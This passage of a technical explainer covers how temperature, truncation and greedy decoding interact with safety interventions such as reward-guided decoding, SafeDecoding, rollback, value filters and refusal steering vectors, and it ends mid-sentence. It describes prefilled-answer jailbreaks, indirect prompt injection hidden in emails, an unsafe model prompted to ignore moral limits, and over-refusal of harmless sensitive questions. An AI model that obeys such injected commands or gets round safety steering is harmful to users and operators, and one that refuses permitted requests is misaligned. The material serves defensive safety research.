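Most methods use one of two formulas. The first is the exponential form, $P'(v) \propto P(v)\, e^{\beta r(v)}$, where $r(v)$ is the token's rating, or reward, and $\beta$ is the strength. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used an early version for tasks such as completing couplets and making translations more formal. Its classifier reads the text so far plus a candidate token and estimates the probability $s(v)$ that the text will have a desired attribute. By Bayes' rule, multiplying $P(v)$ by $s(v)$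 and rescaling gives the model's distribution over texts with that attribute. This is the exponential form with $r = \ln s$ and $\beta = 1$.

Suppose a safety classifier scores the five tokens in the running example as follows:

| First token | Base probability | Safety score | Guided, all tokens | Top-p 0.9, then guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.218 | 0.423 |
| "Here" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.352 |
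| "To" | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.225 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.345 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.138 | 0 |

Guiding the full distribution raises the chance of a refusal from 7% to 48%. If top-p runs first, only the three complying tokens remain, so guidance can only move probability among them and the chance of a refusal is zero.

The second formula compares two language models, one safe and one unsafe, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

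$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha\,(z^+_v - z^-_v).$$

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this version in *DExperts* to make text less toxic. It is equivalent to the first formula with a reward of $\ln(P^+(v)/P^-(v))$ and a strength of $\alpha$. If the two models assign the same probability to every token, the main model's probabilities don't change.

### Temperature and the strength of guidance

In logits, guidance adds $\beta r(v)$ to each token. As with a fixed bias, a later temperature divides this amount by $T$, while an earlier one leaves it alone. These are the chances of a refusal in the example, without truncation:

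| Temperature | No guidance | Guidance before temperature | Guidance after temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 70% |

At a temperature of 0.5, guidance applied after temperature scaling has only half the relative strength, because the scaling doubles the logit lead of "Sure".

Applying a low temperature after guidance also magnifies the classifier's errors. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no reward is off by more than $\eta$, the errors can shift at most $\tanh(\beta\eta/2)$ of the probability between tokens, where $\beta$ is the guidance strength. With $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the limit is 24%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 afterwards doubles the effective strength and raises the limit to 46%.

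### Rating only the likeliest tokens

A reward model may need a separate calculation for each token in the vocabulary, so most methods save time by preselecting a short list of candidates and rating only those. Preselection is a form of truncation and has the same risk, because a refusal token outside the list can't appear.

In the example, keeping only the top three tokens produces no refusals, while keeping four produces refusals 40% of the time. Stronger guidance doesn't help if the list is too short. With only "Sure", "Here" and "To" available, raising $\beta$ makes the model open with "To" more often, because "To" has the highest safety score of the three.

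Liu and colleagues truncated first to keep out the unreliable tail of unlikely tokens, which guidance might otherwise promote. Their method applies top-p 0.9 to the main model's logits, adds the difference between the safe and unsafe models' logits, and then samples without further truncation. For example, a nonsense token might have a logit of −6 in the main and safe models and −12 in the unsafe one, while "Sure" has a logit of 3.40 in all three. With $\alpha = 2$, guidance would raise the nonsense token to 6, above "Sure". Truncating first prevents this, but it also prevents guidance from promoting an unlikely refusal.

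Truncating before applying guidance did little harm in these tests. Across 10,000 non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts, and guidance cut this to 12.8%. Guidance worked about as well on a version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI's API returned only the top 100 tokens. A non-toxic prompt usually has many likely, harmless continuations, so truncation leaves plenty of safe tokens to promote, but it may leave none when the request is harmful.

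How far refusal tokens fall in the ranking must therefore be measured. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed that they often remain near the top even when an attack succeeds. In their example, Vicuna-7B gives "Sure" a much higher probability than "I", "Sorry" and "As", but these are still among its most likely tokens. This supports preselecting by rank, as top-k does, more than it supports top-p, which can discard the second-ranked token if the first is likely enough.

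The same method can also differ between papers. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, adjusted a model's predictions with a reward signal and reported a 19.56% higher average reward under greedy decoding. Later papers used ARGS as a baseline, with three different procedures:

- *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) takes the top 25 tokens, adds the weighted reward to their raw logits and picks the highest total.
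- Hu and colleagues take the top ten, also add the reward to the logits, and then sample at a temperature of 1 with no top-p.
- Einbinder and colleagues use 40 candidates, add the weighted score to each token's probability, and pick the highest total.

A safety score has a much larger effect when it is added to probabilities than when it is added to logits. With a weight of 1 and the safety scores above, adding to probabilities gives "I" a total of 1.00 and "Sure" 0.65, so the model refuses. Adding to logits gives "Sure" 3.45 and "I" 1.87, so the model complies. For "I" to have the higher total, the weight must exceed 2.76 with logits, compared with 0.61 with probabilities.

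### Choosing candidates from two models

SafeDecoding uses a second model to choose the candidates as well as to reweight them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the main model on refusals of 36 harmful requests to create a safer expert. At each of the first few steps, their method takes the top $k$ tokens from both models and keeps those on both lists, using the smallest $k$ that yields a required number of shared tokens. It then combines probabilities instead of logits:

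$$F(v) = P(v) + \alpha\,(P_{\text{expert}}(v) - P(v)),$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Requiring a token to appear on both lists can exclude every refusal. Suppose an expert for the running example gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "Sorry" 0.35 and "Sure" 0.03. The first token that the two lists share is "Sure", at $k = 3$. If the method requires only one shared token, the model always opens with "Sure", whatever the value of $\alpha$. Requiring two shared tokens extends each list to four tokens and adds "I" to the candidates.

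Xu and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as compatible with top-p, top-k, greedy decoding and beam search. All of these can run after the intervention, but they don't preserve its effect. In the example, with two shared tokens required and $\alpha = 0.3$, "I" has roughly a 26% chance, but "Sure" is still the most likely token, so greedy decoding would never open with a refusal.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, changed the candidate rule to address the problem of missing refusals. Their expert is a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which they fine-tuned to stop a harmful answer even after it has begun. It also proposes tokens for the large model to check, which speeds up generation. The method switches between two ways of choosing candidates:

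- The intersection keeps tokens that both models rank highly, much as SafeDecoding does. If it contains none of the large model's favourite tokens, the method uses the large model's own list. This protects the quality of ordinary answers, since the small model is much less capable.
- The union keeps every token on either model's top-ten list, so the small model can introduce a refusal that the large one ranks too low.

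After every seven tokens, the method calculates the share of tokens that the small model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. A low share suggests that the large model is complying while the small one is proposing a refusal, so the method switches to the union. The paper's text describes this rule, but its pseudocode reverses the condition and would choose the intersection when the share is low.

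In the running example with the same expert, the union of the two top-ranked tokens contains "Sure" and "I". With $\alpha = 0.8$, the strength that Wang and colleagues used for the union with Llama 2, "I" gets 0.49 and "Sure" gets 0.144. After rescaling, the model opens with "I" 77% of the time, whereas the intersection would keep only "Sure". But every answer starts with the intersection, so the union cannot take effect before the eighth token.

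This delay suits the attack that the paper mainly studies, in which an attacker has already written the start of a harmful answer. When the attacker supplied 20 tokens, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 34.2% to 5.8% on Llama2-7B and from 68.8% to 10.3% on Vicuna-7B. SafeDecoding barely changed either rate. On a test of harmless but sensitive questions, Llama2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% with no defence, 20.8% with the new method and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. The new method reduced accuracy more for the larger Llama2-13B, whose score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

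Stronger guidance sometimes weakened the defence. When Wang and colleagues raised the intersection's strength from 0.4 to 0.6, the success rate of the 20-token attack rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the combined distribution then agrees with the small model more often, so the method is less likely to switch to the union.

All these experiments used greedy decoding, so they don't show how the method of converting the combined values into probabilities would affect sampling. The paper mentions softmax as one option. In the example, applying softmax to 0.49 and 0.144 gives "I" a 59% chance, while simple rescaling gives it 77%. Greedy decoding picks "I" in both cases, but sampling would produce different refusal rates under the two methods. For Vicuna, the union's strength was 2, at which the value for "Sure" would be −0.54. Simple rescaling doesn't work with negative values, so a developer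 who wanted to sample would have to choose another method before setting a temperature.

### Contrastive decoding and its cost

Hu and colleagues measured what happens when guidance runs on every token of every answer. Their version of contrastive decoding has no safe third model, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an unsafe model with a system prompt that tells it to ignore moral and legal limits:

$$z'_v = z_v - \alpha z^-_v.$$

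As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell by almost half, to 6.55%, but the quality score for responses that were already safe dropped from 64.5 to nearly zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that guidance should act only where a response is going wrong.

The formula itself probably contributes to the damage. On a harmless request, the two models may largely agree. If their logits are identical, the formula gives $(1-\alpha)z_v$, which has the same effect as a temperature of $1/(1-\alpha)$. The experiment used a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the effective temperature would be 1.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.8 at $\alpha = 0.75$. At $\alpha = 1$, every token would be equally likely. A version that Liu and colleagues tested in *DExperts* avoids this with $(1+\alpha)z_v - \alpha z^-_v$, which leaves the logits unchanged when the models agree.

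Hu and colleagues subtracted the unsafe logits before applying their sampling settings, which included top-p 0.8 and top-k 20. Guidance could therefore promote a refusal from anywhere in the vocabulary, but it could also promote nonsense. Their ARGS variant, which preselected ten tokens, still had a quality score of 53.1 at the highest strength, but it reduced harmful responses only to 11.6%. The two methods also used different temperatures and top-p settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preselection.

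Subtracting logits can also strengthen a later bias. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) run an image-reading model on both the real image and a version obscured by random noise, then subtract a multiple of the noisy image's logits from the real image's. A separate judge model decides whether the request is safe in that scene, and the method raises or lowers the logits of refusal tokens accordingly in roughly the first five steps.

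If the noise doesn't change the logits in the running example and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the subtraction halves the gap between "Sure" and "I" from 2.48 to 1.24. A refusal boost of 2 would then change the greedy choice, which it wouldn't do without the subtraction. The same boost can therefore have different effects even when temperature and truncation stay fixed.

### Rollback triggered by a safety check

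The rollback system that Hu and colleagues built applies guidance only after a guard model flags the text. With contrastive decoding at $\alpha = 1$, rollback raised the quality score from 0.01 to 49.6 and further lowered the share of harmful responses, from 6.55% to 4.57%. For the ARGS variant at its highest strength, rollback lowered harmful responses from 11.59% to 6.59% and slightly improved quality. Having the model criticize its own answer gave the best balance of safety and quality, with about as few harmful responses as contrastive decoding and a quality score of 56.0.

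These safety figures may be too favourable because the same classifier was both the guard during decoding and the judge of the final responses. If it misses a kind of harm, the system won't roll back, and the evaluation won't count the response as harmful.

The success of rollback also depends on where guidance is applied in the pipeline. Suppose the guard flags every complying answer in the running example, and the system returns to the first token for up to five new attempts. If guidance acts on the full distribution, each attempt has a 48% chance of opening with a refusal, so there is a 96% chance that at least one of the five will. If guidance is applied after top-p 0.9, all five attempts fail.

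When attempts run out, the system keeps generating, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful response can still get through. They suggest that the system could fall back on a fixed refusal, which would work whatever the candidate set contained.

More retries helped less than a longer buffer. With a 20-token buffer and up to 28 retries, harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%. With a single retry and a buffer of up to 60 tokens, they fell to about 1%, with a similar or shorter wait for the user. A longer buffer lets the system return to an earlier point, where a safe continuation may still be likely. Missing candidates could also explain why extra retries stopped helping, but the experiment didn't test this.

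Temperature had some effect on recovery. When the model criticized its own answer, harmful responses were fewest and waiting time was shortest at a temperature of 1.1, above the usual 0.7. The paper's explanation is that some randomness helps the model find a safe path, while too much makes the text worse.

### A filter with a limit on unnecessary interventions

Einbinder and colleagues use a hard threshold instead of reweighting. A small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the value $V$ of each candidate token: the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model chooses that token and then continues as usual. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the rest:

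$$P_c(v) \propto \begin{cases} P(v) & \text{if } V(v) \ge c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the system draws one token and accepts it if its value is high enough. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none does, it takes the one with the highest value.

The filter can interfere with an answer that would have been safe anyway, if the estimated chance of safety dips along the way. The paper limits how often this happens. Let $p$ be the chance of a safe answer to a given prompt without the filter. With perfect values,

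$$\Pr(V \text{ falls below } c \mid \text{safe answer}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where the average is over prompts that led to safe answers.

The proof tracks the ratio

$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

as the model writes. It starts at 1, and among safe answers its expected next value always equals its current one. A result called Ville's inequality says that a non-negative quantity like this has at most a $1/L$ chance of ever reaching a level $L$. When $V_t$ falls below $c$, the ratio exceeds $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$, and substituting this for $L$ gives the bound.

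For a prompt that gets a safe answer 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 would disturb at most 5.3% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 1.3%. The bound is not useful for the running example. If the safety scores are the true values, only 13.75% of answers are safe, and the bound at a threshold of 0.5 is above 100%.

Real classifiers make errors, so Einbinder and colleagues also set the threshold from data. They collect safe answers from the unfiltered model and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest threshold that keeps the rate of unnecessary intervention below a target. The rate is guaranteed to stay below the target even with a poor classifier, provided these calibration answers and the answers in use are exchangeable, which in effect means they come from the same distribution.

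The measured rates closely followed the targets, but a strict target limited how much the filter could improve safety. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, 84% of the unfiltered responses were harmless. With a 5% target, 83% of responses were unchanged and 83% were harmless. With a 45% target, the harmless share rose to 93.5%, but only 44% of responses were unchanged.

At comparable settings, the filter produced a higher share of harmless responses than controlled decoding, which is based on the exponential formula. The gap was largest on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where 93.5% of the filter's responses were harmless, compared with 79.5% for controlled decoding. On two other datasets, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The same Llama-3.1-8B judge labelled the classifier's training data and graded the results, so the evaluation could miss the same errors as the classifier.

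### Whether the guarantees survive other decoding steps

The limit on unnecessary interventions applies to a particular sampling distribution. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A 95% of the time and token B 5% of the time. Answers that begin with A are safe 99% of the time, and answers that begin with B are safe 30% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 blocks B. Overall, 95.6% of answers are safe, so the bound on the share of safe answers disturbed is 4.7%. Blocking B disturbs 1.6% of them, which is within the bound.

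If the user sets a temperature of 2 for the first token, B's probability rises to 18.7%, and blocking it disturbs 6.5% of the answers that would otherwise have been safe. This exceeds the original bound of 4.7%, but not the bound of 16% recalculated from the new probabilities. At the original temperature, top-p 0.9 would remove B before the filter could, so no intervention would be counted.

A developer can keep the guarantee by calibrating the threshold with the same temperature, truncation and order of decoding steps that users will get. If customers can choose their own temperature, the developer would need a separate threshold for each temperature or a limit on which ones customers can choose. Einbinder and colleagues state the exchangeability condition but don't discuss how changes in temperature or truncation would affect it.

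The filter's effect on safety depends less on later steps. A finished answer has a true value of either 1 or 0, so a filter with perfect values would allow only safe answers. This would still hold if temperature and truncation came after the filter, because they can't restore a token it has removed. An imperfect classifier doesn't guarantee this, and later settings can make its mistakes more or less common.

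Applying a temperature after exponential guidance can break the guarantee that guidance provides. Einbinder and colleagues show that choosing the guidance strength separately at each step can keep the average value of the next token above a target. This limits only the average, so low-value tokens remain available. In the running example, guidance produces an average safety score of 0.51, which would meet a target of 0.5. Applying a temperature of 2 afterwards lowers the average to 0.48, below that target.

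Truncation before the filter is a more serious problem, because the theory assumes that at least one available token passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and no truncation, 40 draws from the running example include at least one refusal 94.5% of the time. This falls to 24% at a temperature of 0.5, and to zero after top-p 0.9 truncation. The system then falls back on the highest-valued token it has drawn, usually "To", and begins to comply with the harmful request.

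## Steering vectors and the steps that follow them

A steering vector acts before any logits exist, so developers can't accidentally apply it in the wrong order relative to temperature or truncation, as they can with a custom processor in vLLM. But every later step still acts on the result. For example, if a required format allows only an opening brace as the first token, steering can't make the model start with "I".

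### Building and adding the vector

A refusal vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Developers add a multiple of it, $\alpha\mathbf{v}$, to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer.

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so adding the vector makes refusals more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* notes that the vector's length is meaningful as well as its direction, because it equals the distance between the average harmless activation and the average harmful one. Adding the vector at $\alpha = 1$ moves the harmless average exactly to the harmful average.

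The recipe leaves several choices open. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), researchers take activations from prompts, answers or both, and use either the last token or an average over all tokens. They also add the vector at different times. *What Drives Representation Steering?* adds it at every generated token, whereas *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds it only while the model reads the prompt and for the next three steps.

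A steering vector always acts before temperature, but decoding settings can still affect the vector itself if it is built from answers that a model wrote. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, built vectors from correct and incorrect answers to medical exam questions, once with answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and once at 0.1. At the layers that best separated the kinds of error, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Differences in sample size and in the mix of errors didn't explain the low similarity.

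### When steering equals a logit bias

The last step inside the model multiplies the final activation $\mathbf{h}$ by an output matrix $\mathbf{W}$, which has one row for each token. If a developer adds the vector immediately before this multiplication, the logits become

$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the prompt, so steering at this point is the same as adding a logit bias of $\alpha\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}$, with a separate value for each token in the vocabulary. Temperature scaling applied afterward divides this bias by $T$, as it does any earlier bias.

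Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a close match to this description in real models. They trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the unsteered model about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favoured token was "Step", and under greedy decoding adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it also disturbs later tokens, a drawback it shares with a logit bias that stays on throughout the answer.

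### What normalization and earlier layers change

Most language models normalize the final activation before multiplying it by $\mathbf{W}$, so the equivalence with a logit bias is only approximate. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the numbers in the activation, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of those numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation limits how far steering can change the logits, whereas a logit bias can change them by any amount. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as $\alpha$ grows, the logits approach those of the normalized steering vector alone, which do not depend on the prompt.

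Normalization can also make a steering vector act like a temperature. Suppose a vector is perpendicular to $\mathbf{h}$ and equally long, has an average of zero like $\mathbf{h}$, and gives zero when multiplied by $\mathbf{W}$, so that it favours no token. Adding it makes the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and normalization then divides every logit by $\sqrt{2}$, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.41. In the five-token example with top-p 0.9, "I" returns to the candidate set and begins 8.9% of answers, although the vector is unrelated to refusal. Because this change happens inside the model, it comes before truncation even in llama.cpp, which applies its own temperature after truncation.

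Models have neurons that work this way without any steering. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares the effect of one to manually raising the temperature, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalization from GPT-2 models and found that these neurons lost almost all their influence on the output. A steering vector that overlaps with the directions of these neurons should flatten the distribution, in addition to whatever it does to refusal tokens.

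When a vector is added at an earlier layer, the layers after it transform it before it reaches $\mathbf{W}$, and the result depends on the text. Sinii and colleagues measured how a vector added at one layer changed the activations at later ones. One layer later, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. The directions diverged in the middle layers and became more similar again near the output. The average change that early vectors produced at the output also had little in common with the effect of the last-layer vector.

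Treating a steering vector as a logit bias still helps predict whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) multiplied steering directions by the output matrix to see whether they favoured the intended token. Across five models, the test's ranking of concepts correlated with how easily they could be steered, at 0.86 to 0.91. Liu reports that refusal directions usually favour sensible tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot". But Liu's direction for medical reasoning errors favoured unrelated fragments such as "Knight" and "Engel", and steering along it didn't improve accuracy.

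### The minimum strength that truncation imposes

If steering raises only the logit of "I", it is subject to the same threshold as a logit bias. At temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, users see no change until the logit has risen by 0.47, although the probability of "I" before truncation has by then grown from 5% to 7.8%. Just above 0.47, the chance of sampling "I" jumps from zero to about 8.6%.

The position of the threshold depends on the later steps, even though the steering itself hasn't moved:

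| Decoding settings | Rise needed for "I" to appear | Chance of "I" just above it |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.9, either order | 0.47 | 8.6% |
| T = 0.5, truncation first | 0.47 | 1.5% |
| T = 0.5, temperature first | 1.38 | 8.7% |
| T = 2, truncation first | 0.47 | 18.2% |
| T = 2, temperature first | None | 12.6% with no steering |
| Greedy | 2.48 | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, a vector that raises "I" by 1 would produce refusals 4.2% of the time in an engine that truncates first and never in one that applies temperature first, even with the same values of $\alpha$, temperature and top-p.

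A real steering vector changes many logits at once, so its effect on a single token may not keep growing. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the probability of most tokens rises with $\alpha$, peaks, then falls as a few others gain most of the probability. They saw the same pattern in experiments on real models. Suppose each unit of $\alpha$ raises the logit of "I" by 1 and that of "Sorry" by 2. With top-p 0.9, "I" opens about 16% of answers at $\alpha = 2$. Above about 3.55, "Sorry" has more than 90% of the probability, so top-p removes every other token, including "I". Every answer then opens with a refusal, but a developer who counted only answers beginning with "I" would think the steering had failed.

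### Choosing the strength

Researchers often judge a steering vector by its effect on logits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the difference between the logits of a wanted and an unwanted token. In the example, a rise of 0.4 narrows the gap between "Sure" and "I" from 2.48 to 2.08. This is an improvement by that measure, but with top-p 0.9 it would produce no additional refusals.

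Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering may raise the probability of a group of tokens while leaving them too unlikely to appear often in a sample, so a test based on generated text shows almost no effect. Drawing more samples would eventually reveal the change, unless truncation removes the tokens by setting their probability to zero.

Greedy decoding has the opposite problem, since it can turn a small change into a complete switch. Under greedy decoding, the model never opens with "I" at a rise of 2.4 and always does at 2.5. With sampling at a temperature of 1 and top-p 0.9, it opens with "I" 39% of the time at 2.4 and 42% at 2.5. A developer who used greedy decoding to find the smallest effective $\alpha$ might therefore expect the model to refuse every time, but get refusals less than half the time when sampling.

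*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) tests steering with greedy decoding so that random variation doesn't obscure the vector's effect, and *Fusion Steering* (2025) uses greedy decoding to make tuning reproducible, leaving sampling to future work. A value of $\alpha$ chosen with greedy decoding still needs another test under the decoding settings that users will get.

Some experiments that nominally use sampling are close to greedy decoding. *Steering by Influence* (2026) generated text for its toxicity tests with a temperature of 1, top-k 50, a repetition penalty of 1.2 and top-p 0.3. In the five-token example, top-p 0.3 leaves only the most likely token however much steering raises "I", so the threshold is again 2.48. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses two safety benchmarks, with sampling at a temperature of 1 for StrongREJECT and greedy decoding for HEx-PHI. The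 steering strength and layers are the same for both, but a difference between the scores could come from the decoding as well as from the questions.

### Steering under different decoding settings

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether an intervention on activations still works when the model samples its answers. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Their intervention uses a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 that separates instructions from data:

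$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \lambda \max(0,\ \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{d} \rangle - \mu_{\text{clean}})\, \mathbf{d}.$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{d} \rangle$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction, and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for harmless prompts. Unlike ordinary steering, the edit does nothing to activations below the average, and its size grows with the excess above it. Yu and colleagues applied it at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and ran 300 prompts under each decoding setting:

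| Decoding | Attack success, no intervention | Attack success, with intervention | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 26.0% | 88.3% → 87.0% |
| T = 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 48.4% | 27.5% | 87.8% → 86.4% |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 86.5% → 85.1% |

In all three settings, the intervention prevented about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and layer 24 was the best place to intervene. This is good evidence that an effect measured with greedy decoding can persist under moderate sampling.

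The experiment doesn't show whether the order of the later steps matters. Yu and colleagues don't state whether temperature or top-p came first, and they changed both settings together, so the results can't separate their effects. Neither sampled setting has a temperature above 1, where reversing the order can let many more unlikely tokens through. The 95% confidence intervals extend about five points on either side of each attack rate, so the test could also have missed a small effect.

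The results may be stable because the intervention changes some decisions by a wide margin and barely affects others. In a separate test on the same model, Yu and colleagues copied activations from a request for one tool into a request for another. At layers 18 to 22, this shifted the difference between the two tools' logits by 34 to 47. A shift that large would overcome any of the thresholds in the running example, so neither temperature nor truncation would make much difference. But the layer-24 intervention may have shifted the logits less.

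Other steering studies have varied the temperature, with mixed results. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, with five runs at each. Steering improved accuracy by a similar amount at every temperature. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered grammatical tense, using layers and strengths they had chosen under greedy decoding. When they switched to top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7, they found no consistent effect on steering success or the amount of broken text.

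In Liu's medical tests, steering raised accuracy by 2.0 points under greedy decoding, but lowered it by 2.7 points at a temperature of 0.3 and by 1.3 points at 0.7. With only 100 questions, these differences are probably noise. In a larger test with 300 questions at a temperature of 0.8, steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3). Liu suggests that the greater randomness of sampling amplified the harm from a vector that was already disrupting the model's reasoning.

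The decoding method can also change which intervention looks best. Sinii and colleagues compared vectors at single layers with a set of vectors acting on all layers together. At a temperature of 1, no single-layer vector matched the full set, but several did under greedy decoding. Their explanation is that one vector can make the right token the most likely, which is enough for greedy decoding, but still leave the alternatives likely enough that sampling sometimes picks them.

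## Why a misplaced intervention can go unnoticed

A misplaced intervention rarely causes an error. If top-p has already removed every refusal token, adding a bias to those tokens afterward has no effect, but the engine keeps running and the answers stay fluent. A developer who checks the logs or runs a few tests can still conclude that the bias works.

### Logs that leave out the intervention

Engines can return each token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. By default, vLLM calculates these values from the model's raw output, before applying biases, penalties, temperature or truncation.

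Suppose a developer adds a bias of 3 to "I" in the five-token example, at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9. The model then opens with "I" 54% of the time, but the default log still gives "I" a probability of 5%. The `--logprobs-mode` option offers four choices, which would record these values:

| Mode | "I" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| `raw_logprobs` (default) | −2.99 (5%) | −3.91 (2%) |
| `raw_logits` | 0.92 | 0.00 |
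| `processed_logprobs` | −0.61 (54%) | −∞ (0%) |
| `processed_logits` | 3.92 | −∞ |

If a mistake stopped the bias from taking effect, top-p would remove "I" and the model would never open with it. The default log would show 5% either way, so it can't be used to check whether the bias works.

Counting the tokens the model produces reveals the difference. vLLM also returns the rank of each chosen token. If half the answers open with a token that is ranked fourth in the log, with a probability of 5%, a later step must be raising its probability.

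Raw log-probabilities include the effect of a steering vector, because the vector acts inside the model. The default log can therefore show a rise in the probability of "I" under steering even if top-p then removes the token. Raw log-probabilities also include the effect of masks that enforce required formats, because vLLM applies these masks before its sampler records the log-probabilities.

The default changed when vLLM replaced its older engine, V0. According to a comment in the vLLM source code, V0 calculated log-probabilities from the logits it used for sampling, after applying penalties and temperature. After an upgrade, the charted probability of "I" could therefore fall from 54% to 5% even though the model's answers hadn't changed. A developer who responded by raising the bias from 3 to 5.2 would make the model start every answer with "I".

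The upgrade also removed the option to attach custom processors to individual requests. Developers now load processors when the server starts, so they have to adapt an old safety function to the new interface and declare whether it is argmax-invariant.

Processed log-probabilities can also mislead if that declaration is wrong. With the mislabelled processor that adds 5 to "Sorry", a greedy request still gets "Sure". But the logged probability of "Sorry" for that request is 75% if the batch also contains sampled requests and 2% if every request is greedy, so the log can depend on other customers' requests.

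### Greedy tests and sampled answers

Greedy decoding makes tests repeatable, but when a request sets the temperature to 0, vLLM also turns off top-p, top-k and min-p truncation. A greedy test therefore can't show whether truncation removes the tokens that an intervention depends on.

Suppose a developer writes custom decoding code that applies top-p 0.9 and then adds a bias of 3 to "I". Like vLLM, the code switches off truncation for greedy requests. In a greedy test, the bias lifts "I" above "Sure", so every answer opens with "I". Users who sample at a temperature of 1 never get that opening, because top-p removes "I" before the code adds the bias.

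As with steering, a greedy test can miss an effect that sampling would show. A bias of 2 in the correct position changes no greedy answers, but with sampling at a temperature of 1 and top-p 0.9, the model opens with "I" 30% of the time. If the bias also makes the model refuse harmless requests, the greedy test could miss those refusals too.

If a tester samples too few answers, a rare refusal can easily look impossible. With llama.cpp's default settings, the example model opens with a refusal 3.1% of the time, so a tester who draws 50 answers has a 21% chance of seeing none. Even if the true rate is 5%, the tester needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

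Comparing a temperature of 0 with a very low one, such as 0.05, can reveal some misplaced steps in vLLM. Both settings should normally give the same token when one token is clearly ahead. If a processor that bans "Sure" is mislabelled, the request at 0 returns "Sure", while the request at 0.05 returns "Here". The comparison wouldn't reveal the mislabelled bias of 5 on "Sorry". At 0.05, "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 68 after scaling, so both requests return "Sure".

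### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the drafted tokens that the large model checks often come from a smaller model. Let $q(v)$ be the small model's probability for a token and $p(v)$ the large model's. The engine accepts a drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right).$$

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability

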